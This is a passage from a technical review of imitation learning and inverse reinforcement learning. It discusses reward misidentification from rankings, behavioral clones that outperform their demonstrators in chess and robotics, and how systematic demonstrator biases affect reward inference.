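
Nearly all of the advantage comes from curiosity. Adding the imitation reward raised the average score from 4.71 to 5.33 with the exploration bonus, but lowered it from 4.87 to 3.50 without the bonus. Scores varied widely between runs, so it isn't clear that imitation helped at all. The curiosity reward still depended on the demonstrations, which defined what counted as new.

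Many Atari games suit this approach because new screens tend to appear as the player makes progress. On four MuJoCo tasks the gains over GIRIL were smaller, and on Walker2d the two methods were nearly tied, at 998 and 997. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes seeking novelty is aligned with the true reward. That assumption would fail for a robot carrying a tray of glasses, because most new experiences would be bad.

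### Accurate rankings, wrong rewards

A learned reward can rank almost every pair of episodes correctly and still lead to terrible behavior. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this on three simulated robot tasks. They produced episodes by adding noise to a skilled policy, much as D-REX adds it to a clone, but labeled 52,326 pairs of episodes using the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

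| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy scored higher under the learned reward than the successful policy did, so the reinforcement learning step did not cause the failures.

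In the feeding task, almost all recorded episodes approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward was higher for a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. If the mouth is at 0 and the spoon starts at +30 cm, the two measures are identical as long as the spoon stays in front, so comparing those episodes can't distinguish them. But under the signed measure −20 cm scores better than 0, so the robot moves the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

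Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant inputs and noisy preferences often made such errors worse, and that accuracy did not reliably reveal them. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Hiding relevant information also made policies worse. When the reward network's inputs left out the food, feeding success fell from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time.

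This may help explain why ranking methods did well on locomotion. On HalfCheetah, running faster remains better far beyond the demonstrated speeds, so a reward that extrapolates linearly stays correct. In feeding, moving further in the same direction eventually becomes harmful, and the recordings contained few examples from beyond that point. T-REX and D-REX both fix the reward before training the policy, so they cannot correct it when the policy reaches unfamiliar states.

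The theoretical guarantees for rankings are also limited. Brown and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, each random comparison halves the volume of possible reward weights, so seven comparisons eliminate 99% of it. But with 100 weights, a ball with 1% of the original volume still has over 95% of the original radius, so the remaining rewards can differ greatly. Kim and colleagues prove that, on some datasets, ranking methods can keep a constant error even when known limits on how far the demonstrators fall short would nearly determine the best policy. Rankings also don't help when demonstrators are equally good overall but skilled at different parts of a task.

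### What inferring a reward contributes

All of these learners had something that BC lacked. T-REX had a ranking, D-REX had an assumption about noise, and ILDE had a bonus for novelty. All three also trained for millions of steps in the environment.

Practice and IRL achieved much less without the extra information. In the D-REX experiments, GAIL beat the best demonstration in only one of nine tasks, even though it could practice in the environment. BC also beat it in one task, Q*bert. In the table tennis test, adversarial IRL did not significantly improve on the demonstrations until Chen and colleagues added the noise step.

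Inferring a reward is still a natural way to use a ranking. The ranking only compares recorded behavior, but a reward can also score unrecorded behavior, which lets the learner search for something better. In the delivery robot example, the order of two wet routes is useful because it lets the learner infer a penalty for puddles.

But an explicit reward may not be necessary. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) train a policy to beat each demonstration by a margin on every cost feature, such as a lunar lander's distance from its pad and its rate of spin. The method needs neither a ranking nor the features' weights, but as with Syed and Schapire's method, someone must specify whether more or less of each feature is better. Shah and colleagues report true returns competitive with those of existing methods.

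A direct test of what the learned reward adds would be to give a cloning method the same ranking. Brown and colleagues briefly tried this by cloning only the best-ranked demonstrations, and found no cutoff that worked better than using them all. They suspected that too little data remained after selection. They had 12 demonstrations per game and used a cloning method without access to the actions, so the result is weak evidence of what cloning could do with a larger ranked dataset.

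## Can behavioral cloning do better than its demonstrators?

A clone can beat the people or programs it copies, though the common view is that it can't. Brown and colleagues describe imitation as "typically upper-bounded by the performance of the demonstrator", and expect a clone to match the demonstrator's average, or to do slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are close to uniformly random. But the improvement in that case can be large. Clones of weak chess players have ended up rated hundreds of points above those players, with no inferred reward and no practice.

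### How averaging removes mistakes

Suppose many players face the same chess position with two legal moves, and 60% choose the right one. BC reproduces the recorded frequencies, so a clone that samples its moves is also right 60% of the time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that sampling in this way never beats the best demonstrator. If every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the recorded choice in each state, the clone's probabilities are the average of theirs. Its expected reward is then the average of their expected rewards, which can't exceed the highest.

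The clone can improve on this by favoring its likelier moves. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly it does so:

$$p_T(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the right move's probability becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. At temperature zero, the clone in effect takes a majority vote among the players and always plays the most common move, so it is always right in this position.

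Zhang and colleagues prove that a clone beats its best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most common action would beat that demonstrator. The condition holds for a single demonstrator who knows the best action but sometimes acts at random, and also for demonstrators with different strengths. For example, three players might each know the right move in a different third of all positions and otherwise pick at random from four moves. Each player is right half the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4). In every position, the right move makes up half of the players' choices on average and each wrong move makes up a sixth, so a clone at temperature zero is always right.

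The right move must be more common than any single wrong one, though it doesn't need a majority. Errors therefore have to be spread across different moves, at least in the states that decide the outcome. If 60% of players make the same mistake, the clone makes it 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and every time at a temperature of zero.

The theorems also assume unlimited data and demonstrators who cover every state. Chess violates the second assumption, because most positions after about move 15 have never occurred before. Voting can then work only if the network treats similar positions alike.

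### Chess models that beat their training data

Zhang and colleagues tested this with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained 50-million-parameter models on games from the chess site Lichess, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

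At a temperature of 0.001, the model with a cap of 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the model with a cap of 1300 reached about 1500. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. Those two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the model with a cap of 1500 didn't exceed its cap.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues compared the moves the 1000-capped model would choose at different temperatures in positions from 100 games it had played against the weakest Stockfish level.

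| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice | Moves among Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain was about two percentage points per move, which can add up over games that lasted about 38 moves. The gain also varied by position, exceeding five points in some. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably well until they make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

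Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. In positions with more than 100 recorded moves, players' choices varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one.

This is plausible, but the evidence is limited to three overlapping datasets and mostly to openings and endgames, since few positions in the middle of a game recur. Both successful models also stopped near 1500, so the limit might come from the network, which is fairly small and isn't given the board position. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish these explanations.

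### Tests with simulated experts

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled what the demonstrators knew by training GPT-2, a small language model, on sentences about fictional entities from simulated experts. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Temperature zero picks the most likely answer, which acts as a vote among the experts. The correct answer can win with only 20% of the vote because the wrong answers are spread over many alternatives.

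A clone can also beat its demonstrators without lowering the temperature if they act more often where they are skilled. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer who are always right in their own field and right half the time in the other's. Each scores 75% on a test that covers both fields equally. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal texts and the cryptographer writes 90% of the cryptography texts, a clone that samples from those texts scores 95% on the same test. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof, which assumes that both write equally often about everything.

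In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, this kind of specialization gave near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts. This result required many experts who wrote mainly about what they knew. No similar effect helps when one person provides all the demonstrations.

### Maia and the limits of the vote

The chess program Maia showed a similar effect earlier, although its developers wanted it to play like a human rather than win. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced nine versions, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band. Maia plays the move it predicts a human would most likely make and doesn't search ahead, so it is a behavioral clone at temperature zero.

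*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that every version of Maia plays above the level of the players it was trained on. It compares the version trained on 1100-rated players to a committee of those players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), that version was rated 1487 in Lichess blitz, a fast form of chess.

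Averaging may not explain the whole difference. According to the project's code page, CSSLab's *maia-chess*, the Lichess bots use opening books, which supply prepared first moves. In fast games, people also blunder because they are short of time, which doesn't happen to a program. In a later experiment in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), Maia's results against 1100-rated people corresponded to a rating of 1251, a much smaller gain.

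The same paper shows that clones struggle to match strong players. It introduces Allie, a model trained on 91 million human games that takes the players' ratings as input. The table shows how three versions of Allie performed against opponents rated 2500.

| Version of Allie | Performance rating |
|---|---|
| Samples moves at the opponent's level | 2136 |
| Plays the likeliest move for a 2500-rated player | 2260 |
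| Samples moves at the opponent's level, with search | 2528 |

Choosing the most likely move added about 120 points, but the clone was still 240 points short. Strong players often calculate several moves ahead, and a network that chooses a move without doing so may be unable to reproduce the result. Search made up the difference by looking ahead and evaluating positions with estimates that Allie had learned from the outcomes of games.

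More accurate imitation won't necessarily solve this. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced the newest version of Maia, which predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original on the same positions. But that figure measures how accurately it copies people, including their mistakes.

### Cloning only the best recordings

Another way to beat the average demonstrator is to discard the worst demonstrations before cloning. Brown and colleagues saw no benefit from this, but they had only 12 demonstrations per game. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested it on much larger datasets. They kept only the successful episodes for two robot arm tasks, and the 10% of episodes with the highest returns for simulated walking and running.

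| Dataset | Ordinary BC | Filtered BC |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 46% | 94% |
| Picking and placing objects | 45% | 84% |
| Locomotion, one mediocre policy | 54 | 61 |
| Locomotion, a policy's training history | 15 | 69 |
| Locomotion, mediocre and expert policies | 48 | 105 |

The arm results are success rates. The locomotion results are averages over three tasks, on a scale where 100 matches an expert policy.

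The cube task provides the clearest case of a clone exceeding every demonstrator. Its recordings came from five stages of a controller's training, with 300 attempts at each stage, and only 244 of the 1,500 attempts succeeded. Even if a single stage had produced all 244 successes, it would have succeeded only 81% of the time, which is less than the filtered clone's 94%. (The arm results are the best evaluations during training, which makes them slightly optimistic.)

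Filtering helps most when the recordings vary in quality. When they all came from one mediocre locomotion policy, the average gain was small, and the score on Hopper fell from 64 to 61. When they come from a mixture of mediocre and expert policies, filtering mainly keeps the expert's episodes, so a score of 105 is much better than the average demonstrator but only slightly better than the expert.

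Filtering needs a score or a success label for each episode, much as T-REX needs a ranking.

Filtering and voting work in different situations. Suppose demonstrators independently make the right choice 60% of the time at each of ten decisions. Only about one episode in 165 is perfect, or one in 27,000 with 20 decisions. Filtering for perfect episodes discards nearly all the data, while a clone at temperature zero can learn every right choice from the full set. But if demonstrators make the right choice between two options only 40% of the time, voting always fails, and filtering can still succeed if the scores identify the good episodes.

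### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned cloning keeps all the recordings and gives the policy each episode's return as an extra input. At run time, the user enters a high return, and the policy chooses the actions that tended to accompany it. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data, the resulting policy is

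$$\pi(a\mid s,g) = \beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)},$$

where β is the demonstrators' policy and g is the requested return. The fraction increases the probability of actions that made this return more likely.

In one of their examples, demonstrators choose a good action 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. The good action earns 1 point with probability 0.9, and the bad one earns 1 point with probability 0.1. Each action accounts for half of the successful episodes, because 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. A clone conditioned on earning 1 point therefore chooses the good action half the time. It averages 0.5 points, up from the demonstrators' 0.18 but well below the 0.9 it would average by always choosing the good action.

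Conditioning on a high return can also make a clone worse when returns depend on luck. Suppose a safe action always earns 0.9 points, while a gamble earns 1 point one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Only demonstrators who gamble earn 1 point, so a clone conditioned on that return always gambles and averages 0.1. Cloning only the highest-return demonstrations would have the same problem.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound how far this policy can fall below the requested return:

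$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

Here α is the smallest probability, over starting states, that an episode achieves the requested return, and ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual outcome. For ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and ten steps worth up to one point each, the bound is 1.2 points. With 100 steps, it is 120 points, which is more than the 100 available, so it guarantees nothing. If the dynamics are deterministic and the best possible return appears in the data from every starting state, the policy is optimal. However, the number of recordings needed to collect enough such episodes can grow exponentially with the horizon.

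Conditioning on return may not be worth the added complexity when each episode has only one final score. Omori and colleagues compared filtered BC with Decision Transformer, a return-conditioned method. On locomotion, filtered BC averaged 78 and Decision Transformer averaged 75, and Decision Transformer took about three times as long to train.

Scoring individual actions instead of whole episodes reduces the need for a perfect recording. The robotics company Physical Intelligence did this in *π∗0.6* (2025) with a method called RECAP. According to *ExToken* (2026), RECAP learns a value function and uses it to estimate whether each action was better than usual. It then clones the actions with this estimate as a yes-or-no input. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the rate at which robots completed them and roughly halved failures. But it also used new attempts by the robots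 and corrections from people, so selection may explain only part of the gain.

### Routes that nobody took

A behavioral clone can produce an episode that is better than any of its demonstrations. If every chess player blunders once, but in different positions, a clone at temperature zero might play a whole game without blundering. Its moves would still be ones that people chose in the same or similar positions.

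Selecting whole episodes is less flexible than combining parts of them. Suppose one recording reaches a doorway in three moves and then takes nine to reach the charger, while another takes nine moves and then three. Both total twelve, so filtering ranks them equally, although combining their better halves would take only six. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned cloning can't generally make such combinations, even with unlimited data. Reinforcement learning can, because it estimates the value of being at the doorway.

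Neural networks can sometimes combine knowledge from different experts. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two facts known to different experts, so no single expert could answer them. A larger language model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. The model got over 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate step. Zhang and colleagues describe their chess result as removing errors, not as evidence that a clone can find solutions beyond its experts.

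Planning with a reward doesn't have this restriction. It found the better exit in the earlier route example, where a clone at temperature zero takes the more popular long route. It also found the delivery robot's dry detour, although neither wet recording contains the moves needed to complete it.

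## What happens when the demonstrator makes systematic mistakes?

Voting and planning can remove mistakes that vary between attempts, but a mistake that the demonstrator makes every time is harder to remove, whether it comes from a false belief, short-sightedness or a missing skill. For example, a driver who wrongly thinks a road is closed will never take it, however many trips the recordings contain.

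BC copies a consistent error because nothing in the recordings marks it as one. IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so it treats the error as evidence about the goal. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A clone of this student would also start too late. IRL might infer that the student likes to lose sleep over deadlines and then miss them. Assuming the wrong bias could be just as misleading. An algorithm that assumes people overvalue short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

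### Many goals fit the same behavior

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem has no solution without assumptions about the demonstrator. The paper splits the demonstrator into a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the demonstrator's skills, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

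Suppose a commuter can take the highway or the back road, and always takes the highway. At least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for highway | Reward for back road | Planner | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | picks the higher reward | highway |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | picks the lower reward | back road |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | always picks the highway | either |
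| False belief | 0 | 1 | picks the higher reward, but thinks the back road is closed | back road |

Every reward fits, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Recording more commutes doesn't help, since all four explanations predict the same trips. Observing the person in other environments can reduce ordinary reward ambiguity, but it may not help here, because an unrestricted planner could do anything in a new environment.

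A learner that can't exclude any reward has no safe choice. Suppose each of the two routes is worth between −1 and 1. Committing to one route loses 2 points if that route is worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst average loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which shows that no policy can do better in general. For any policy, some reward makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

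### Why simplicity doesn't help

The usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward.

In any compatible pair, running the planner p on the reward R produces the policy π, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But a few extra lines can turn a program for π into any of the first three explanations in the table. The rational version gives a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational version flips the signs of the reward and the planner, and the fixed-rule version outputs π whatever the reward. If describing π takes a million bits and the extra lines take a few hundred, all three explanations are within a few hundred bits of the simplest one possible.

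The true explanation probably takes more bits to describe. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, such as the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. This effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so the policy alone doesn't settle these details. This part of the argument is an informal conjecture. However, flipping the signs of the true planner and the true reward adds only a few bits, so even if the true explanation were among the simplest, simplicity could not distinguish it from one with the opposite reward.

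The theorem matters when the learner tries to do better than the demonstrator, because the compatible pairs then imply different actions. It doesn't affect imitation itself, since every compatible pair predicts the same behavior.

### The goal inference argument

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that nobody knows how to extract a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations.

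More accurate predictions eventually stop helping, because a perfect model of a person leads exactly to mimicry. To outperform the person, the learner must know which parts of the behavior are mistakes, and predictive accuracy doesn't separate mistakes from preferences. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" in IRL. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

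IRL therefore needs assumptions, but fairly weak ones can rule out many explanations. People constantly judge each other's goals and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Assuming that the commuter usually picks the better route rules out the anti-rational explanation. But it also rules out the false-belief explanation, which is a problem if the commuter does have a false belief.

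Other feedback, such as rankings, can also help. If the commuter ranks a rare trip on the back road above the usual one, the rational explanation no longer fits. The learner must then assume that the ranking is sincere and well informed, which is often easier to defend than an assumption about every choice the commuter makes.

### How wrong can the demonstrator model be?

No model of a person is exact, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for a learner with unlimited data, and count an error as harmless if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. They find that when the learner assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, no deviation from that assumption is harmless.

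The Boltzmann model is more robust. It assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected return from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. Suppose the real demonstrator behaves differently but still takes every action occasionally. Skalse and Abate prove that the learner is then guaranteed to find the right optimal policies exactly when the demonstrator's most likely actions in each state are the optimal ones.

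The assumption that the demonstrator's most likely action is always optimal allows for many kinds of noise, but it also removes much of the reason for using IRL in the original environment, because a clone that always takes its most likely action is then optimal too. The guarantee fails if a systematic error makes a wrong action the demonstrator's most common one in some state.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a slightly wrong discount factor isn't guaranteed to lead to a similar set of good policies. Skalse and Abate had expected that it would in their earlier work (2022). The 2024 paper measures the distance between two rewards from 0, if they rank all policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. However small the error in the discount factor, the standard models can't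 guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about the dynamics.

The cause is potential shaping, which adds 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward when the discount factor is 0.99. This addition doesn't change the behavior that the model predicts, for any function Φ. But if the correct factor is 0.98, the same addition equals a harmless term plus 0.01Φ(s′). A Φ of 1,000 in one state then creates a bonus of 10 for entering it, which could easily outweigh the true reward. This matters for short-sighted demonstrators because researchers often represent short-sightedness as a lower discount factor. However, the worst case requires an addition much larger than the true reward, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the class of rewards might exclude it.

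Hong and Bhatia (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They show that small biases designed by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under further assumptions the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the demonstrator. Their experiments with simulated and human data support the second result. Skalse and Abate object that the assumptions include a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. Small modeling errors may therefore be harmless in many practical cases, but nobody can rely on this yet.

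The learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who effectively can't judge a cheaper package on its merits and buys a flashy one instead. A robot that doesn't realize this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, this kind of error pushes the inferred reward towards the opposite of the true one.

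### When irrational behavior reveals more

Systematic errors, like the random noise in the earlier route example, can reveal preferences to a learner with the right model of the demonstrator. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated a car merging into traffic under four possible rewards. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so watching it provided only 0.004 nats of information about the reward, out of a maximum of ln 4, about 1.39. A driver that planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if it valued speed highly enough, and merged normally otherwise. Watching this driver provided 0.696 nats, about as much as narrowing the four candidate rewards to two.

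A far-sighted driver avoids trouble whatever it wants, so its behavior reveals little about its preferences. The short-sighted driver's mistakes depend on its preferences, so they help to reveal them. Behavioral cloning can't use this information and would learn to drive off the road.

The benefit disappears if the learner assumes the wrong model. When Chan, Critch and Dragan treated biased demonstrators as merely noisy, the inferred reward was often less accurate than the learner's guess before it saw any demonstrations. An approximate model was often good enough, however. In many cases the learner needed to know only the type of bias, not its strength, and even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming noise. Each demonstrator was simulated with a single known bias, whereas real people have several at once.

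### Learning the bias from known rewards

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead of assuming it. Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. In one version, they trained it on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, so that it learned how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. They then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the demonstrator's behavior in another 1,000 tasks. This assumes the demonstrator has the same bias in every task.

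A second version assumes that the demonstrator is nearly optimal instead of requiring known rewards. It starts with a planner that imitates an optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

The tests used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. The table shows the true reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. All three columns use a neural planner.

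| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisy | Learned from known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87 | 74 | 87 |
| Short-sighted | 83 | 77 | 81 |
| Overconfident | 88 | 71 | 82 |
| Noisy | 9 | 91 | 91 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7 | 84 | 79 |
| Noisy and easily tempted | 53 | 77 | 99 |
| Average of all 12 | 67 | 80 | 90 |

Learning the bias worked best on average, and the version without known rewards was close behind at 86%. That version's score fell to 3% when Shah and colleagues didn't start it from an optimal planner. This fits the impossibility theorem, because without that starting point nothing favored the true reward over its opposite.

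But the neural planner's own inaccuracy hurt performance. With an exact planner and the assumption that demonstrators were near-optimal, the score was 98% for the optimal demonstrator. Among the five biased demonstrators without noise, it was 88% for the short-sighted one and between 96% and 99% for the other four. For the noisy demonstrator, it was 9%. In these tasks, unmodeled noise lowered the score far more than most systematic errors did.

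Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who takes a needlessly long or risky route to the best square still reveals where that square is, so the learner can plan a better route and stay there. A short-sighted demonstrator may never notice a distant square, which probably explains its lower score. The experiment didn't include BC, but a clone would have copied the poor routes.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

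Data often come from several people with different weaknesses. Ordinary IRL treats them as one demonstrator. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) prove that if the resulting policy matches the demonstrators' average features, it earns exactly their average return.

Their method, IRLEED, gives each demonstrator i two parameters. A bias ε_i is the difference between the reward this person pursues and the true reward r, and a precision β_i measures how reliably they choose good actions. The demonstrator's policy is

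$$\pi_i(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{r+\varepsilon_i}(s,a)\big),$$

where Q is the soft-optimal value of an action under the biased reward. IRLEED compares each person's recorded features with those the model predicts. It uses the difference to update that person's bias, and a precision-weighted sum of all the differences to update the shared reward, so erratic demonstrators have less influence. It doesn't need to know in advance who is skilled, but it does need to know who provided each recording.

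We can't separate the shared reward from the biases using the recordings alone, because adding any amount to r and subtracting it from every ε_i leaves all the policies unchanged. IRLEED therefore penalizes large biases. In a simple linear case where the demonstrators are equally precise, this makes the estimated shared reward the average of the rewards they pursue. Suppose two drivers put weights of 3 and 5 on speed. IRLEED would infer a weight of 4, which is correct if one driver undervalues speed by as much as the other overvalues it. If the true weight is 2, both drivers overvalue speed, and IRLEED's estimate is also too high.

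Beliaev and Pedarsani's simulated tests avoid this problem because each demonstrator has a separate random bias. On small grids with five demonstrators, IRLEED earned 30% more than maximum entropy IRL on average over 121 combinations of bias and noise.

They also compared IRLEED with ILEED, a form of BC that estimates how noisy each demonstrator is. The table shows results on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Each dataset had three demonstrators, and no method had access to the environment. A score of 1 matches the best demonstrator.

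| Demonstrators | ILEED (cloning) | IQ-Learn (ordinary IRL) | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Noisy only | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Biased only | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED clearly beat ILEED, its cloning counterpart, when the demonstrators were biased, and access to the environment can't explain the difference. But ILEED has no parameter for bias, so the advantage could come from IRLEED's richer model of the demonstrators as well as from inferring a reward. IQ-Learn, which doesn't model individual demonstrators, clearly beat ILEED in only one of the four cases. On Cartpole, a simpler balancing task, IRLEED and ILEED tied at 1.05 with biased demonstrators and no noise.

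The Atari tests combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players. IRLEED scored 910 on Space Invaders and 9,336 on Q*bert, compared with 802 and 5,511 for ILEED. The human recordings had different colors and frame timing, so the scores partly reflect how well each method handles mismatched data. On Hopper, IRLEED made better use of a mixture of good and bad demonstrators than IQ-Learn, but both methods did better with the best demonstrator's recording alone. If someone can identify the best demonstrator, discarding the others may work better than modeling them.

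### Narrowing the set of possible rewards

The method by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, relies on a declared limit ε_k on the shortfall of each demonstrator k. It keeps every reward r that satisfies

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where J_r is the average return under r. These conditions are linear in the reward and a supporting value function, so a standard linear program can search the set if there are few enough states.

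The approach suits cases where demonstrators lack a skill, because it draws weaker conclusions from what they don't do. In the earlier grid test, most demonstrators ignored any given portal, which led maximum entropy IRL to infer that using it was a poor choice. Kim and colleagues' method infers only that ignoring the portal loses no more reward than the declared limit. It can then use the one demonstrator who takes the portal to rule out rewards under which taking it would be a bad choice.

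In an easier version of the test, each new demonstrator knew every portal the previous one knew, plus one more, so the twentieth was optimal. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the true optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward shrank from 0.428 to 0.002 with Kim and colleagues' method, and from 0.594 to 0.330 with the baseline.

In Kim and colleagues' language model test, the baseline fit a reward to these demonstrators using the wrong model and succeeded 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from a reward that scores all answers equally. Their own method's success rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five.

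In theory, a new demonstrator is certain to narrow the set if its limit is below α/|Z|, where |Z| is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new one spends outside those pairs. With 500 visited pairs and α = 20%, the limit would have to be below 0.0004, but Kim and colleagues used 0.1 for every demonstrator in the grid tests. This guarantee therefore can't explain their results, although a demonstrator that doesn't meet the condition may still narrow the set.

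They also didn't compare the method with BC. In the language model test, where each demonstrator knew only one tool, a clone trained on their pooled answers would probably have learned mostly wrong tool calls, but one given each demonstrator's specialty could have selected the right ones. If every demonstrator lacks the same skill, the set of rewards still includes some under which that skill is useless.

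### Where each method is safer

IRL is safer than BC when the demonstrator's behavior in other situations can correct the error. Suppose the delivery robot's demonstrator meets ten pairs of puddles, each with the same detour as before. It goes around nine pairs but always drives through the tenth, which it can't see. BC copies this error even if it always takes its most likely action. IRL with a single penalty for all puddles infers a penalty of about 2.1 from the nine detours in ten, as in the earlier example, and plans a detour around all ten pairs. IRL would lose this advantage if it used a separate penalty for each puddle.

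IRL is also the better choice when the demonstrator takes a poor route to a good destination, as in Shah and colleagues' grids, provided the learner knows the dynamics. It can help when different people make different errors, if each recording is labeled with the person who made it.

An error about what is good or safe is more dangerous when everyone shares it. Suppose a driver overestimates the car's grip, and an engineer gives IRL speed as its only feature.

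| Speed (km/h) | True return | How often the driver chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 10% |
| 80 | 6 | 30% |
| 100 | −10 | 50% |
| 120 | −30 | 10% |

The driver averages −5.7, and so does a clone that copies these frequencies. A clone that always takes its most likely action drives at 100 and gets −10. The driver's average speed is 92, slightly above the 90 expected from random choice, so maximum entropy IRL infers a reward that increases with speed. A learner that fully optimizes this reward always drives at 120 and gets −30.

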